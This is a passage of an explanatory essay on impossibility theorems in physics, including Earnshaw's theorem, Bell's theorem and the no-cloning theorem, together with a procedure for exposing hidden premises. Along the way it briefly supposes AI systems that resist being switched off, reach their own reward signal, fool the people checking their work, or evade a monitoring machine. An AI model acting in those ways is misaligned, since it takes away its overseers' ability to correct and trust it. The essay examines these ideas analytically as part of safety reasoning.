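Supersymmetry also did not do what the physicists of the 1960s had wanted. When the symmetry is exact, the particles it relates have equal masses, so it could not explain why neutrons are heavier than protons. Physicists now explain that difference by the quarks inside the two particles.

No experiment has found supersymmetry in nature, including searches at the Large Hadron Collider. If it were exact, there would be a boson with the same mass and charge as the electron, and experimenters would have noticed it long ago. Any real supersymmetry must therefore be hidden, with partner particles too heavy or too elusive to have been detected so far. These failed searches count against particular supersymmetric theories, but the theories are still counterexamples to the claim that no consistent theory can combine the symmetries. A description of a safe superintelligence could likewise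 refute a proof that such a machine is impossible without giving any reason to expect that one will exist.

### Changing the setting: the Nielsen-Ninomiya theorem

Many calculations about the strong force are too hard to do by hand, and computers cannot represent every point of continuous space. Physicists therefore replace space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice, and repeat the calculation with smaller and smaller spacings. The lattice makes handedness difficult to simulate. A fast electron is right-handed if it spins one way relative to its direction of motion and left-handed if it spins the other way. The weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, acts on left-handed electrons and not on right-handed ones, so a simulation of it has to treat the two differently.

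In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that left-handed and right-handed particles always appear in equal numbers on an ordinary lattice. *Localization of Electronic States in Hybrid Nano-Ribbons in the Non-Perturbative Regime* (2022) lists the theorem's conditions. The theory has to be discrete, the same everywhere on the lattice, and local, meaning that points directly influence only nearby points. It also has to be Hermitian, which guarantees that energies are real numbers.

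Blum and Shamir (2026), in *Domain wall fermions*, illustrate the problem with a particle that has no mass and lives in one dimension, where being right-handed just means moving right. In continuous space its energy E equals its momentum p, in suitable units. The slope of a graph of energy against momentum gives the velocity, and here the slope is always 1, so the particle always moves right. On a lattice with spacing a, the simplest replacement for this rule is

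E = sin(ap)/a

With a = 1, a momentum of 0.1 gives an energy of 0.0998, almost the same as before. But the sine curve returns to zero at p = π. Its slope there is −1, so low-energy particles near that point move left, and the simulation contains two kinds of particle instead of the intended one.

A better formula would not remove the extra particles, because on a lattice two waves whose momenta differ by 2π/a have the same value at every grid point and so are the same wave. The energy graph therefore has to repeat, and an unbroken curve that rises through zero must fall through zero before it repeats. In four dimensions, the simplest lattice produces sixteen particles where there should be one. A graph with a sudden jump would avoid the extra crossing, but it requires distant points to influence one another directly. Blum and Shamir report that such theories always become inconsistent once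 the particles interact with a force field.

Physicists at first accepted the theorem's limits. One method reduces the sixteen particles to four and leaves the three extra ones in place. Another makes the fifteen unwanted particles so heavy that they drop out, but it mixes left-handed and right-handed particles, which separate again only as the lattice spacing shrinks to zero.

In 1992 David Kaplan proposed adding a fifth dimension. Handedness exists only in spacetimes with an even number of dimensions, so a five-dimensional theory has no left-handed or right-handed particles for the theorem to apply to. *Lattice QCD at the end of 2003* quotes Kaplan calling the extra dimension the loophole "through which the fermions have wriggled". He made the mass in the equations negative on one side of a four-dimensional wall and positive on the other, which traps a massless particle at the wall. Its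 wave shrinks with the distance s from the wall as e^(−Ms), where M is the mass on that side. The wave of a particle with the opposite handedness would grow with distance, so that particle cannot be trapped. At low energies, the physics on the wall is that of a four-dimensional world with particles of only one handedness.

The theorem assumed a finite number of variables at each point of the four-dimensional lattice. *Lattice Matrix Elements and CP Violation in B and K Physics* explains that Kaplan's construction breaks this assumption, because each point has a line of further points behind it in the fifth dimension. But the number of variables is infinite only if the line is infinitely long, and no computer can store an infinite line. A finite fifth dimension has another wall at its far end, which traps a particle of the opposite handedness. The numbers of left- and right-handed particles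 are then equal again, as Nielsen and Ninomiya proved they must be, but the unwanted particle is far away. In the simplest case, without forces, the effect of each particle on the other shrinks as e^(−ML), where L is the distance between the walls. If ML is 10, this factor is about one part in 22,000.

Whether this is good enough depends on the theory being simulated. The theory of the strong force needs both left-handed and right-handed quarks, so the particle on the far wall supplies the missing half. Blum and Shamir consider the goal "fully achieved" for this theory, although the method requires more computation. Kaplan originally wanted to simulate theories in which a force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, as the weak force does, and the particle on the far wall is a major obstacle to that. Dardashti lists the Nielsen-Ninomiya theorem among results that physicists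 have got around, which is fair for the strong force but overstates the progress on Kaplan's original problem.

Proofs about AI can also depend on their setting. A result about one machine acting alone may not hold if a second machine monitors it. But the monitor could then have the same problem, much as the unwanted particle reappeared on the far wall.

### Changing the target: time crystals

The laws of physics are the same at every point in space, yet the atoms in a grain of salt form a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. Physicists say that the crystal spontaneously breaks the symmetry of space. The laws are also the same at every moment. In *Quantum Time Crystals*, Wilczek (2012) asked whether matter could also break the symmetry of time, by moving in a regularly repeating way without anything driving it. He wanted the motion to occur in the ground state, the state of lowest energy,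 and admitted that this was "perilously close" to a perpetual motion machine.

Wilczek started from the fact that a superconducting ring with a suitable magnetic field through it carries an electric current in its ground state. The current is steady, so nothing about the ring changes with time. He then imagined particles on such a ring that attract one another and gather into a lump. If the current carried the lump round the ring, an observer at one point would see it pass repeatedly for ever.

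Patrick Bruno soon showed that the rotating lump was not the ground state of Wilczek's model, because a stationary arrangement had less energy. Wilczek accepted this but suggested that some other model might work. Bruno (2013), in *Impossibility of Spontaneously Rotating Time Crystals*, then proved that no model of this general type could. He calculated how the lowest energy changes when the lump turns at speed Ω. The magnetic field could in principle have contributed a term proportional to Ω, which would have made slow rotation in one direction cheaper than rest. Bruno found that this term is always exactly zero. For slow rotation, what remains is

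E(Ω) − E(0) = ½IΩ²

where I measures the lump's resistance to turning and is positive. He also proved that faster rotation always costs energy.

Bruno's proof covers rotation on rings, and physicists proposed other designs to avoid it. In *Absence of Quantum Time Crystals* (2014), Watanabe and Oshikawa attributed part of the confusion to the lack of a definition. An obvious definition would require the average value of some quantity to oscillate. Such averages never change in equilibrium, but Watanabe and Oshikawa did not think this settled the question, because the same reasoning applied to space would rule out ordinary crystals. A finite crystal in equilibrium is equally likely to be in any position, and averaging over the positions blurs out the pattern. The two physicists looked instead at whether a measurement in one place is correlated with a later measurement far away. In a time crystal,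 this correlation would keep oscillating however large the system was. Without the requirement of distance, a single atom could count as a time crystal.

They then proved that in the ground state this correlation can change by at most Ct/V over a time t, where V is the system's volume and C is a constant. Doubling the volume halves the maximum change, and in an infinitely large system the correlation does not change over any finite time. The proof requires forces that weaken with distance, and other physicists have since proposed time crystals with long-range forces.

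Watanabe and Oshikawa's separate proof for equilibrium at higher temperatures contained a mistake. In *A Brief History of Time Crystals* (2019), Khemani, Moessner and Sondhi found that the proof swaps the order of two infinite limits, which is valid only if correlations between nearby points die away fast enough. That condition is close to what the proof was meant to establish. They thought the conclusion was probably true anyway, and *Proof of the absence of long-range temporal orders in Gibbs states* (2019) set out to close the gap. A hidden premise in a proof therefore doesn't always mean that the conclusion is false.

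Physicists today mostly study a different kind of time crystal, made from a chain of atoms that behave like small magnets, each pointing up or down. A pulse flips all the magnets at regular intervals. Each magnet returns to its original direction after two pulses, so the pattern repeats half as often as the pulses. With isolated magnets, this result would be trivial and fragile. If each pulse turned them by 178 degrees instead of 180, they would be 90 degrees out after 45 pulses. In a time crystal, the forces between the magnets and irregularities in the chain keep the rhythm at exactly two pulses despite such errors. *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (2019) stresses that some rigidity of this kind is needed to exclude trivial cases. The system also absorbs no net energy from the pulses in the long run.

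This is a real form of order, but it does not contradict the proofs. The proofs cover systems whose laws do not change with time, and a system that receives regular pulses has no ground state in Wilczek's sense. Watanabe and Oshikawa had already warned that oscillations out of equilibrium were well known and "should not be called time crystals without a further justification". Khemani and colleagues offer one by defining a time crystal as a stable clock made of very many interacting parts that does not run on a continuing supply of energy. They argue that this definition keeps what was interesting in Wilczek's idea, which is a good reason to use the name. But Wilczek had asked whether a clock could arise where there was none before, and the experimenter's pulses are already a clock. The driven systems therefore address a different question and do not escape the proofs. *A Decade of Time Crystals*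 (2022) likewise concludes that his original idea did not work and that nobody yet knows how to realise it.

The meaning of "controlled" could shift in the same way. If someone proved that people cannot fully control a superintelligence, an engineer might respond by building a machine that nearly always obeys. That might be all anyone needs, but it would not refute the proof.

Recent work has come closer to Wilczek's idea. Ogami and Tajima (2026), in *Open Quantum Time Crystals without External Thermodynamic Resources*, asked whether a system could become a time crystal through contact with surroundings that are themselves in equilibrium, with no pulses and no outside supply of energy. They found a model in which this happens. The model's correlation stays at 1/12 in isolation, but in contact with surroundings at absolute zero it becomes cos(Ωt)/12, which oscillates without fading. They also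 proved a new no-go theorem: under their conditions, friction-like effects of the surroundings can never create a time crystal, and any contribution must come from a change in the system's own energy levels. In their model, this change acts like a magnetic field that makes the small magnets turn. Once the system is in contact with its surroundings, the oscillation occurs in a stable state that is neither the ground state nor thermal equilibrium, so it doesn't contradict what Watanabe and Oshikawa set out to prove.

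## Impossibility results that have held, and what the record supports

Some impossibility results have held despite every attempt to get around them. Nobody has found a way to copy an unknown quantum state, or a local hidden-variable theory that matches experiment. The second law of thermodynamics also still stands, despite Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment that seemed to violate it. In two of these cases, the attempt to get around the result relied on an unstated premise.

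### The no-cloning theorem

In 1981 the physicist Nick Herbert sent the journal *Foundations of Physics* a design for a device that would send messages faster than light. He called it FLASH, for "First Laser-Amplified Superluminal Hookup". It used pairs of entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked however far apart they are. Herbert used photons, but spin illustrates the idea equally well. Suppose Alice and Bob, in distant laboratories, each hold one particle of a pair. If Alice measures spin along x, Bob's particle then behaves as if it had a definite spin along x, opposite to her result. The same holds for y if she measures along y. Bob cannot normally tell which measurement she made, because either way his own is equally likely to give +1 or −1.

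In Herbert's scheme, Bob copies his particle with a laser before measuring. Suppose Bob makes 20 copies and measures them all along x. If Alice measured along x, all 20 results agree. If she measured along y, each copy gives a random result, and all 20 agree only about once in 524,000 attempts. Bob would learn at once which measurement she had chosen.

In *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name* (2003), Peres admits that as a referee he recommended publishing this paper, although he knew it was wrong. It contradicted relativity, but its argument did not mention relativity, so the mistake had to be somewhere else, and he expected the search for it to be productive. Ghirardi, the other referee, recommended rejection. He recalls in *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning* (2013) that his report already contained the essential argument for the no-cloning theorem. William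 Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published that argument in 1982, as did Dennis Dieks.

Ortigoso (2017), in *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*, gives a proof that takes two lines. It uses only the fact that quantum mechanics is linear. If a process turns state A into A′ and state B into B′, it must turn any combination aA + bB into aA′ + bB′. Suppose a machine copies "up" into "up, up" and "down" into "down, down". By linearity, it turns the combination a(up) + b(down) into

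a(up, up) + b(down, down)

But two real copies of the combination would be

a²(up, up) + ab(up, down) + ab(down, up) + b²(down, down)

The machine's output matches two real copies only if a or b is zero. If a and b are equal, up-or-down measurements on two real copies would disagree half the time, while measurements on the machine's two particles would never disagree. So no machine can copy every state.

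This does not completely rule out FLASH, because Herbert might not have needed perfect copies. *Quantum cloning*, by Scarani, Iblisdir and colleagues, describes a machine, designed in 1996, that copies any spin state with a fidelity of 5/6, where 1 is perfect. *Experimental test of the no signaling theorem* (2007) reports that the noise in the best possible copies is too small to explain why FLASH fails. The full explanation also comes from linearity. Without a message from Alice, Bob's results depend only on the average state of his particle over her possible results, and this average is the same whichever measurement she makes. A linear process cannot turn identical averages into different ones. Peres showed that a non-linear process generally could, so FLASH could work only if quantum mechanics were non-linear, and experiments have found no sign of that.

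The no-cloning theorem has held, but many people wrongly took it to mean that nobody can keep backup copies of quantum data. In *Encrypted Qubits can be Cloned*, Yamaguchi and Kempf (2025) showed how to make any number of perfect copies of a qubit (a two-state quantum system, such as a spin) if noise scrambles each one. A separate set of qubits records the noise and serves as the key. Unscrambling one copy uses up the key, so there is never more than one readable copy. In *Experimental demonstration that qubits can be cloned at will*, Yamaguchi, Rullkötter and colleagues (2026) tested this on IBM quantum processors with up to 77 scrambled copies. With as many as 27, the recovered qubit was still entangled with its original partner.

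### Bell's theorem

Bell criticised von Neumann's proof and suggested looking for a better one that replaced the arbitrary assumptions with a condition of locality. He soon found one himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) sets out the theorem's assumptions. Locality means, roughly, that nothing done to one particle affects a distant one faster than light, and that any link between their results comes from their shared past. Measurement independence means that the hidden variables are not correlated with the experimenters' choices of what to measure. The theorem also assumes that each measurement has a single result.

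Suppose Alice chooses between two magnet positions and Bob does the same, and every result is +1 or −1. In the simplest kind of local theory, each pair of particles carries four values in advance: A₁ and A₂ for Alice's two positions, and B₁ and B₂ for Bob's. Now consider

S = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂)

If B₁ and B₂ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. S is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. The same limit applies to local theories that involve chance. For suitable magnet positions, quantum mechanics predicts an average of 0.707 for each of the first three products and −0.707 for the last, which gives an average S of 2.83.

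Each pair of particles yields only one of the four products, so experimenters have to measure each of the four averages on a different group of pairs. Measurement independence guarantees that each group is a fair sample.

Experiments since the 1970s have mostly agreed with quantum mechanics, but until 2015 each left at least one of two loopholes open. A signal might have had time to travel between the two sides, or the detectors might have missed so many particles that the ones they caught were unrepresentative. Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both at once. They used electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart, a distance light crosses in 4.27 microseconds. Each side chose its setting at random and finished measuring within 4.18 microseconds, and they counted every trial. In 245 trials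 they found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. A local theory would have had at most a 3.9% chance of doing as well, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) notes that two other groups got similar results with photons within three months. In one of those experiments the corresponding chance was below one in 10³⁰.

The experiments leave several ways out, and each has a price.

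| What one gives up | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No influence faster than light | Bohm's theory | A preferred "now" across all of space, which relativity does without |
| A cause for every correlation | Some theories with irreducible chance | Distant results match and nothing in their past explains why |
| Single results | Many-worlds interpretation | Every possible result happens, each in its own world |
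| Causes before effects | Retrocausal theories | A later choice of setting affects the particles when they leave their source |
| Measurement independence | Superdeterminism | Random choices in experiments may not be random in the way that matters |

Superdeterminism would be the most direct way to save local hidden variables, and Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, notes that it has attracted recent attention for this reason. But in one of the 2015 photon experiments, the settings depended partly on digits of π and on data from *Monty Python and the Holy Grail* and episodes of *Star Trek*. A superdeterministic theory has to explain why these matched the particles' hidden variables in just the right way. The same reasoning could be used to dismiss any drug trial, since one could always suppose that the coin tosses happened to put the patients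 who were going to recover in the treatment group. *Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* (2026) accepts that no experiment can close this loophole, and says that physicists usually reject superdeterminism because it would undermine scientific inference in general. Hance (2019), in *Counterfactual restrictions and Bell’s theorem*, proposes a milder reading, on which some measurements that the experimenters seemingly could have made instead were not possible. Bell said he would listen to such a theory if someone produced one, but would not try to make one himself.

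Von Neumann's conclusion was easy to reject because no experiment supported his assumption that additivity held within his hypothetical subgroups. Bell's is harder to reject because most physicists had good reasons to believe each of his assumptions.

### Maxwell's demon

According to the second law of thermodynamics, heat does not flow by itself from a cold body to a hot one, and no engine that runs in a cycle can turn heat from a single source entirely into work. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, who controls a door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so one chamber heats up and the other cools, apparently without any work.

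In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle, finds out which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push the partition to the other end. As it pushes, the molecule draws heat from the walls and does kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the demon could repeat this forever with no other effect, the second law would be false.

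But the demon now has a record of "left" or "right", which it must erase to complete the cycle. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, and Charles Bennett used this result in 1982 to argue that erasure requires at least as much work as the demon gained. A large blank memory would only postpone the erasure. In 2012 experimenters erased a one-bit memory made from a single trapped particle, and the heat released approached Landauer's limit.

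Physicists were confident that Maxwell's demon could not break the second law long before they agreed on why. Szilard had attributed the offsetting entropy to the demon's measurement, but Bennett argued that measuring can in principle produce almost none. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton object that arguments for Landauer's limit often assume the second law, in which case they cannot be independent evidence for it. This is a fair criticism of the standard explanation, but it does not make the demon a counterexample to the law. Anyone who proposes a working demon still has to show that the whole machine, including its memory, returns to its starting state. The law that survived is slightly weaker than the original, which small systems do briefly violate by chance.

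### What the record supports

The claim that most no-go theorems get escaped needs a count, and nobody has one. Famous examples are a poor substitute because escapes may be retold more often than theorems that held. Suppose physicists had proved 100 no-go theorems and escaped 10 of them. If writers retold 9 of the escapes and 9 of the 90 theorems that held, half of the stories would be about escapes.

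The history of no-cloning shows how easily people overlook a theorem that holds. Ortigoso found that James Park had published a proof in 1970, in the first issue of the journal that later printed Herbert's paper. By 2017 only 11 papers had cited Park's, and none of them mentioned the proof. Peres was an author of two of the 11. The theorem became well known only after Herbert proposed a spectacular way to violate it.

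The record is also biased in the other direction, since some theorems may have lasted only because they discouraged the people who would have found a way around them. Anyone counting in 1950 would have listed von Neumann's proof among the successes. Even with a complete list, people would disagree over whether cases such as driven time crystals count as escapes.

Dardashti gives two arguments that no-go theorems are unreliable as reasons for abandoning a goal. One is that physicists got round earlier theorems, so they may get round the current ones. His examples are von Neumann's proof, the Coleman-Mandula and Nielsen-Ninomiya theorems, and a 1980 theorem about whether gravitons (hypothetical particles of gravity) can be made of other particles. Physicists got round all four, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

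A different choice of historical examples supports the opposite conclusion. *Arrival-time distributions as a probe of the preferred foliation* (2026) proposes a new method of faster-than-light signalling and considers whether the failure of Herbert's FLASH proposal means this one will fail too. It answers by examining the specific flaw in FLASH, whose laser could not copy as required. This is a better approach than counting failures, although the long record of failed signalling schemes is still a good reason to expect another mistake.

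Dardashti relies mainly on his other argument, which starts from the structure of the theorems. A no-go theorem rules out a goal only if all the theorem's assumptions are secure. Experiments can support the physical assumptions but give much less support to the choice of mathematics, and nobody can list all the alternatives to try. He concludes that a new theorem is best treated, "at first", as a guide to what one might change.

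This argument doesn't depend on a biased sample, but it applies to every no-go theorem and so cannot show which ones will fail. Judging that requires looking at the evidence for each assumption and at how hard people have tried to do without it. Dardashti says that failed attempts to replace an assumption make the impossibility more credible. By that standard no-cloning is very secure. The record therefore justifies checking the assumptions of an impossibility proof, but not expecting the proof to fail just because it proves an impossibility.

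### How far the comparison carries to AI

The no-cloning theorem has a one-line premise supported by a century of experiments. Bell's theorem sets a limit that experimenters can test by checking whether S is above 2. Most arguments about advanced AI have nothing comparable. For example, people can disagree about whether a given system is a counterexample to the claim that every capable AI will resist being switched off, and nobody can yet test a superintelligence. Some of these arguments are theorems, but it is often unclear whether their premises are true of any machine that people will build.

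These differences should lower confidence on both sides. An informal argument has more room for hidden premises than a proof does, so nobody should treat the case for disaster, or the case that a superintelligence would be harmless, as a law of physics. An optimist also can't dismiss a proof that AI is uncontrollable by pointing to von Neumann's, since the new proof might hold up, as Bell's has. Finding a gap in an argument that AIs will seek power removes one reason to expect them to, but does not show that they won't. Proposed safe designs need the same scrutiny as the demon. If a design relies on people to check the AI's work, a full account has to include how those people avoid being fooled.

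Physicists also cannot choose whether nature is linear, while engineers can choose many of the facts that arguments about AI depend on, such as whether a machine can reach its own reward signal. A premise might therefore be true of only some companies' systems. Cuffaro (2016), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some quantum no-go theorems lose their force when the question is what people can build. Bell's theorem, for example, does not stop an ordinary computer from printing results with S = 2.83, because its programmer can let the simulated Alice and Bob share their settings. Whether that counts as success depends on what the programmer wanted to show.

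## A procedure for finding hidden premises

Dardashti's analysis of no-go theorems is a good start for finding unstated assumptions in an argument, because it covers the mathematics and setting of a proof as well as its claims about nature. With some additions, it becomes a procedure for checking any universal claim, including the many claims about AI that nobody has tried to prove.

### Dardashti's analysis

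Dardashti defines a no-go result as a contradiction between the physical assumptions, mathematics and framework on one side and the goal on the other, sometimes together with background beliefs that physicists are unwilling to give up. In Bell's theorem, the conflict is with a background belief. Physicists can write down a local theory of hidden variables, but it will disagree with experiment.

Physicists often respond by giving up the goal, because nobody has achieved it yet and everything else looks like established physics. Dardashti objects that the other parts are not equally well established, and that physicists choose the framework mostly for convenience.

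He draws five lessons. No-go theorems are more complex in structure than people usually say. A theorem does not settle which of its parts to give up. It therefore has no unique implication, and two physicists who trust different parts can draw different conclusions from the same proof. Their mathematics deserves more attention than it usually gets. Finally, no-go theorems are "(at first) best understood as go theorems", because they show which routes to a goal are worth trying.

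He says "at first" because trying these routes can also strengthen a theorem. For example, one could try to escape Bell's theorem by denying that experimenters choose their measurements freely. But Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, describe a later proof that involves no choices. There are three observers, each of whom always makes the same measurement, and each pair receives particles from its own source. Local hidden variables still cannot reproduce some of the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts. This proof assumes instead that the three sources are independent, which a determined sceptic could also deny.

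The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) similarly treats theorems about AI as contradictions that can direct research even before anyone knows whether a solution exists.

### The seven steps

The procedure applies to any universal claim, whether or not it comes with a proof.

1. Write out the conclusion with its exact scope.
2. List the stated premises.
3. Search for a countermodel, a described case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails.
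4. Name the premise that would exclude the countermodel.
5. Ask what supports that premise: logic, experiment, convenience or habit.
6. Restate the claim with the premise included.
7. Check whether the restated claim still does the work people ask of it.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 come from Dardashti, who warns that vagueness about the goal causes confusion, separates the parts of a proof and compares the support for each. The four kinds of support listed here are not his. The other steps extend his analysis. He identifies the missing premise of the Coleman-Mandula theorem by using a way around the theorem that physicists had already found, and he gives no method for finding new ones.

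Failing to find a countermodel proves little, since someone may find one later. Even if an argument needs no further premise, its stated premises may be false, so it also helps to check what supports them.

The last step matters because people can prove that something is impossible when it isn't what they needed. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, give an example from the US Forest Service, which in the mid-1990s had to plan land use around a proposed oil and gas lease. It wanted to consider the preferences of the oil company, local industries and government bodies. Arrow's theorem, from 1951, seems to show that this cannot be done fairly. When at least two voters rank at least three options, no rule for combining their rankings can meet all of a short list of democratic conditions, one of which is that no single voter decides everything.

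Freeborn and colleagues compare the theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. Arrow proved that one combination does not open the lock, but people can try others. One assumption is that voters may rank the options in any order. The Forest Service's plans had a natural order, which made some rankings unlikely, and a majority vote can give a consistent result when the rankings are suitably restricted. The Forest Service also needed only a plan that the people involved would think fair enough not to challenge, not a rule that met Arrow's conditions. The lock comparison suits this case better than physics because the Forest Service could choose its own procedure.

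### Earnshaw's theorem

In 1842, Samuel Earnshaw published a theorem that explains why a magnet flips over or slides off when you try to float it above another. The theorem is a good test of the procedure because its proof is short and people have found several ways around it.

**Steps 1 and 2** identify the conclusion and the stated premises. The conclusion is that no static arrangement of charges or magnets can hold a body in stable suspension. "Stable" means that the body returns to its place after a small push in any direction. A body can still balance for a moment, as a pencil can on its point. The stated premises are that the arrangement is static and that electric, magnetic and gravitational forces obey their usual laws. For charges and masses, this means the force falls with the square of the distance.

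These laws restrict how the body's energy U can vary from place to place. In the empty space around the sources,

∂²U/∂x² + ∂²U/∂y² + ∂²U/∂z² = 0

Each term is a second derivative, which measures how the energy curves along one direction. If the term is positive, the energy rises on both sides, as in a valley, and the body returns after a push. If it is negative, the energy falls on both sides, as on a hilltop, and the body moves further away.

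In suitable units, the energy of two positive charges a distance r apart is 1/r. Its second derivatives are 2/r³ along the line between them and −1/r³ in each of the two perpendicular directions, so they sum to zero. Energies add, so the sum is also zero for any number of charges. For a positive charge halfway between two fixed ones, at a distance of 1 from each, the second derivatives are 4 along the line and −2 in each sideways direction. The charge returns if someone pushes it towards one of its neighbours, but any sideways push sends it away.

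To be stable in every direction, a body would normally need all three numbers to be positive, but then they could not add up to zero. A fuller proof covers the case where all three are zero. The energy at any point equals its average over a small sphere around it, so it cannot be lower there than everywhere nearby. The same reasoning applies to a permanent magnet, which acts like two opposite poles close together.

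**Step 3: a countermodel.** *Of flying frogs and levitrons* (Berry and Geim, 1997) describes experiments in which Geim and others floated water drops, hazelnuts and a live young frog inside a coil with a steady magnetic field of about 16 teslas. The objects only bobbed gently. The theory predicted a stable zone 20 millimetres high, and a small plastic sphere stayed up over a range of about 17 millimetres.

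An apparent countermodel also needs checking. A few paramagnetic objects, which are weakly attracted to magnets, also seemed to float in the coil. Berry and Geim report that a rising air current was holding them up. When the experimenters blocked the current with gauze, the objects slid to the wall.

**Step 4: the missing premise.** Water, and therefore a frog, is diamagnetic, which means that a magnetic field makes it weakly magnetic in the opposite direction. A stronger field makes it a stronger magnet, whereas Earnshaw's proof requires the body's magnetism to be fixed. The magnetic part of the frog's energy is proportional to B², the square of the field strength, and

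∇²(B²) = 2(|∇Bx|² + |∇By|² + |∇Bz|²)

Here ∇² is the sum of the three second derivatives, and the terms on the right measure how quickly each component of the field changes across space. These terms are squares, so the sum cannot be negative, and the energy can have a minimum. Gravity does not affect the sum, because the energy needed to lift a body rises linearly with height. For paramagnetic materials the magnetic energy has the opposite sign, so the sum cannot be positive and stable suspension remains impossible.

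A spinning top called the Levitron floats above a magnetic base for a different reason. The missing premise here is that the magnet's axis stays fixed. Spin stops the top from flipping over, but Simon, Heflinger and Ridgway (1997), in *Spin stabilized magnetic levitation*, point out that this is not enough to explain its stability. According to Berry and Geim, the top's axis also has to follow the direction of the field as the top drifts. It does this by precessing, which means slowly circling as a tilted top does. If the top spun too fast, it would precess too slowly, its axis would hardly turn, and Earnshaw's proof would apply again.

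"Fixed magnetism" therefore contains two assumptions, fixed strength and fixed direction, and the Levitron breaks only the second. Dardashti recommends splitting assumptions like this because giving up one part may be enough.

Feedback can also levitate a body. A sensor tracks the body, and a circuit weakens an electromagnet when the body gets too close and strengthens it when the body moves away. Gibbs and Geim (1997) give the magnetic levitation train at Birmingham Airport as an example. Feedback breaks the stated premise that the arrangement is static, so it is not a countermodel and does not reveal a hidden premise.

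**Step 5: support for the premise.** Experiments strongly support the laws of force behind the proof. The assumption of fixed magnetism is mainly a convenience, not a law of nature. It is a good approximation for a strong permanent magnet. For water, the error is usually too small to notice because water's magnetic response is only about nine parts in a million, but a 16-tesla field makes that response important.

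A premise can also look like a law because it appears in textbooks. *Levitation in an "almost" electrostatic field* (2012) explains that an electric version of the frog experiment would need a material with negative electric susceptibility, one that responds against an electric field, and concludes that such levitation is not feasible in a purely static field. Textbooks give a standard argument that the susceptibility is positive in "all bodies". Castles, Fells and colleagues (2017) note in *Active metamaterials with negative static electric susceptibility* that this argument depends on an unstated premise of thermal equilibrium, and a device with a power supply need not be in equilibrium. They built a device that senses an electric field and uses an amplifier to respond against it. An ordinary material increases the capacitance (charge held per volt) of two metal plates. This device reduced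 it from 669.8 to 339.9 picofarads, which corresponds to a susceptibility of −0.49.

**Step 6** is to restate the claim with the missing premise included: no static arrangement can hold a body in stable suspension if the body's charges and magnetism are fixed. *Stable levitation of ring magnets* (2026) similarly limits the claim to static permanent magnets in three-dimensional space.

Naming the premise is safer than listing the known exceptions. *Quantum rotations of nanoparticles* (2021) recounts that, after the Levitron, people believed a magnet could be stably trapped only if the fields oscillated or the magnet rotated. Rusconi, Pöchhacker and colleagues then showed in theory, in *Quantum Spin Stabilized Magnetic Levitation* (2017), that a tiny magnet could levitate in a static field without rotating, because the electron spins that make it magnetic can stabilise it much as rotation stabilises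 a top. The list of exceptions omitted this case, but the premise that the magnet's direction is fixed already put it outside the argument.

Looking for further exceptions can also show that a claim is stronger than it seemed. Quantum fluctuations create small forces between uncharged objects, which might have provided another way to levitate things. *Constraints on stable equilibria with fluctuation-induced forces* (2009) rules this out for ordinary materials in a vacuum, although a small object can be stable inside a cavity filled with a suitable medium.

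**Step 7: what the claim still rules out.** The restated theorem still rules out a toy that balances ordinary bar magnets without spin, power or support. It doesn't rule out a floating train or show that levitation always uses energy. The frog's coil consumed 4 megawatts, but this power only heated the coil, and Berry and Geim note that a superconducting magnet could hold the frog up with no power supply.

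People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a theorem because they found a case it doesn't cover. Skulls in the Stars' *levitation and diamagnetism or leave earnshaw alone* (2009), a physics blog post, quotes a hobbyist who levitated a magnet at home and called Earnshaw's theorem "mumbojumbo". The hobbyist admitted that diamagnetism probably fell outside the theorem, "but who cares". The theorem is still true, and it explains why the hobbyist needed a diamagnetic material, though the attitude is reasonable for someone who only wants to float a magnet.

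### Two ways to misuse the steps

One mistake is to treat any imaginable countermodel as a refutation. A countermodel must be possible in the sense the claim requires and fall within its scope. The levitating frog refutes the claim that no static magnet can hold anything up, but it doesn't show that one fridge magnet can float above another. Similarly, a consistent description of a superintelligence that accepts being switched off would not refute a forecast that the systems companies are likely to build will resist. But the forecast would need its own evidence, because it could no longer rest on a claim about every possible AI.

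A countermodel can refute a universal claim and still be far from a working system. The electric device of Castles and colleagues refutes the textbook claim about all bodies and makes stable levitation in a static electric field more plausible. But the version that responded by itself had only one cell, used an external amplifier and power supply, and did not levitate anything.

The other misuse is to check only the claims one dislikes. Harrigan's story appeals to people who enjoy seeing experts proved wrong. Gray (2004), in *Ignorance = Maglev = Bliss*, credits Harrigan's success to "complete ignorance of Earnshaw's theorem" and concludes that it is "much better to assume that it can be done". But Simon, Heflinger and Ridgway report that several physicists told Harrigan he was wasting his time and that he carried on anyway, so he was not ignorant of their objections the whole time. The inventors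 who assumed they could build a perpetual motion machine are also a counterexample to Gray's advice. It works only when the goal is achievable, which is usually what people are trying to find out.

Even people who have just exposed a hidden premise can overlook gaps in their own claims. In 2017, Castles and colleagues wrote that their device could reach any susceptibility between −1 and 0. *Lower (negative) bounds on the static electric susceptibility of non-equilibrium cubic crystals* (2023) points out that they had not fully justified this claim, either in theory or by experiment.

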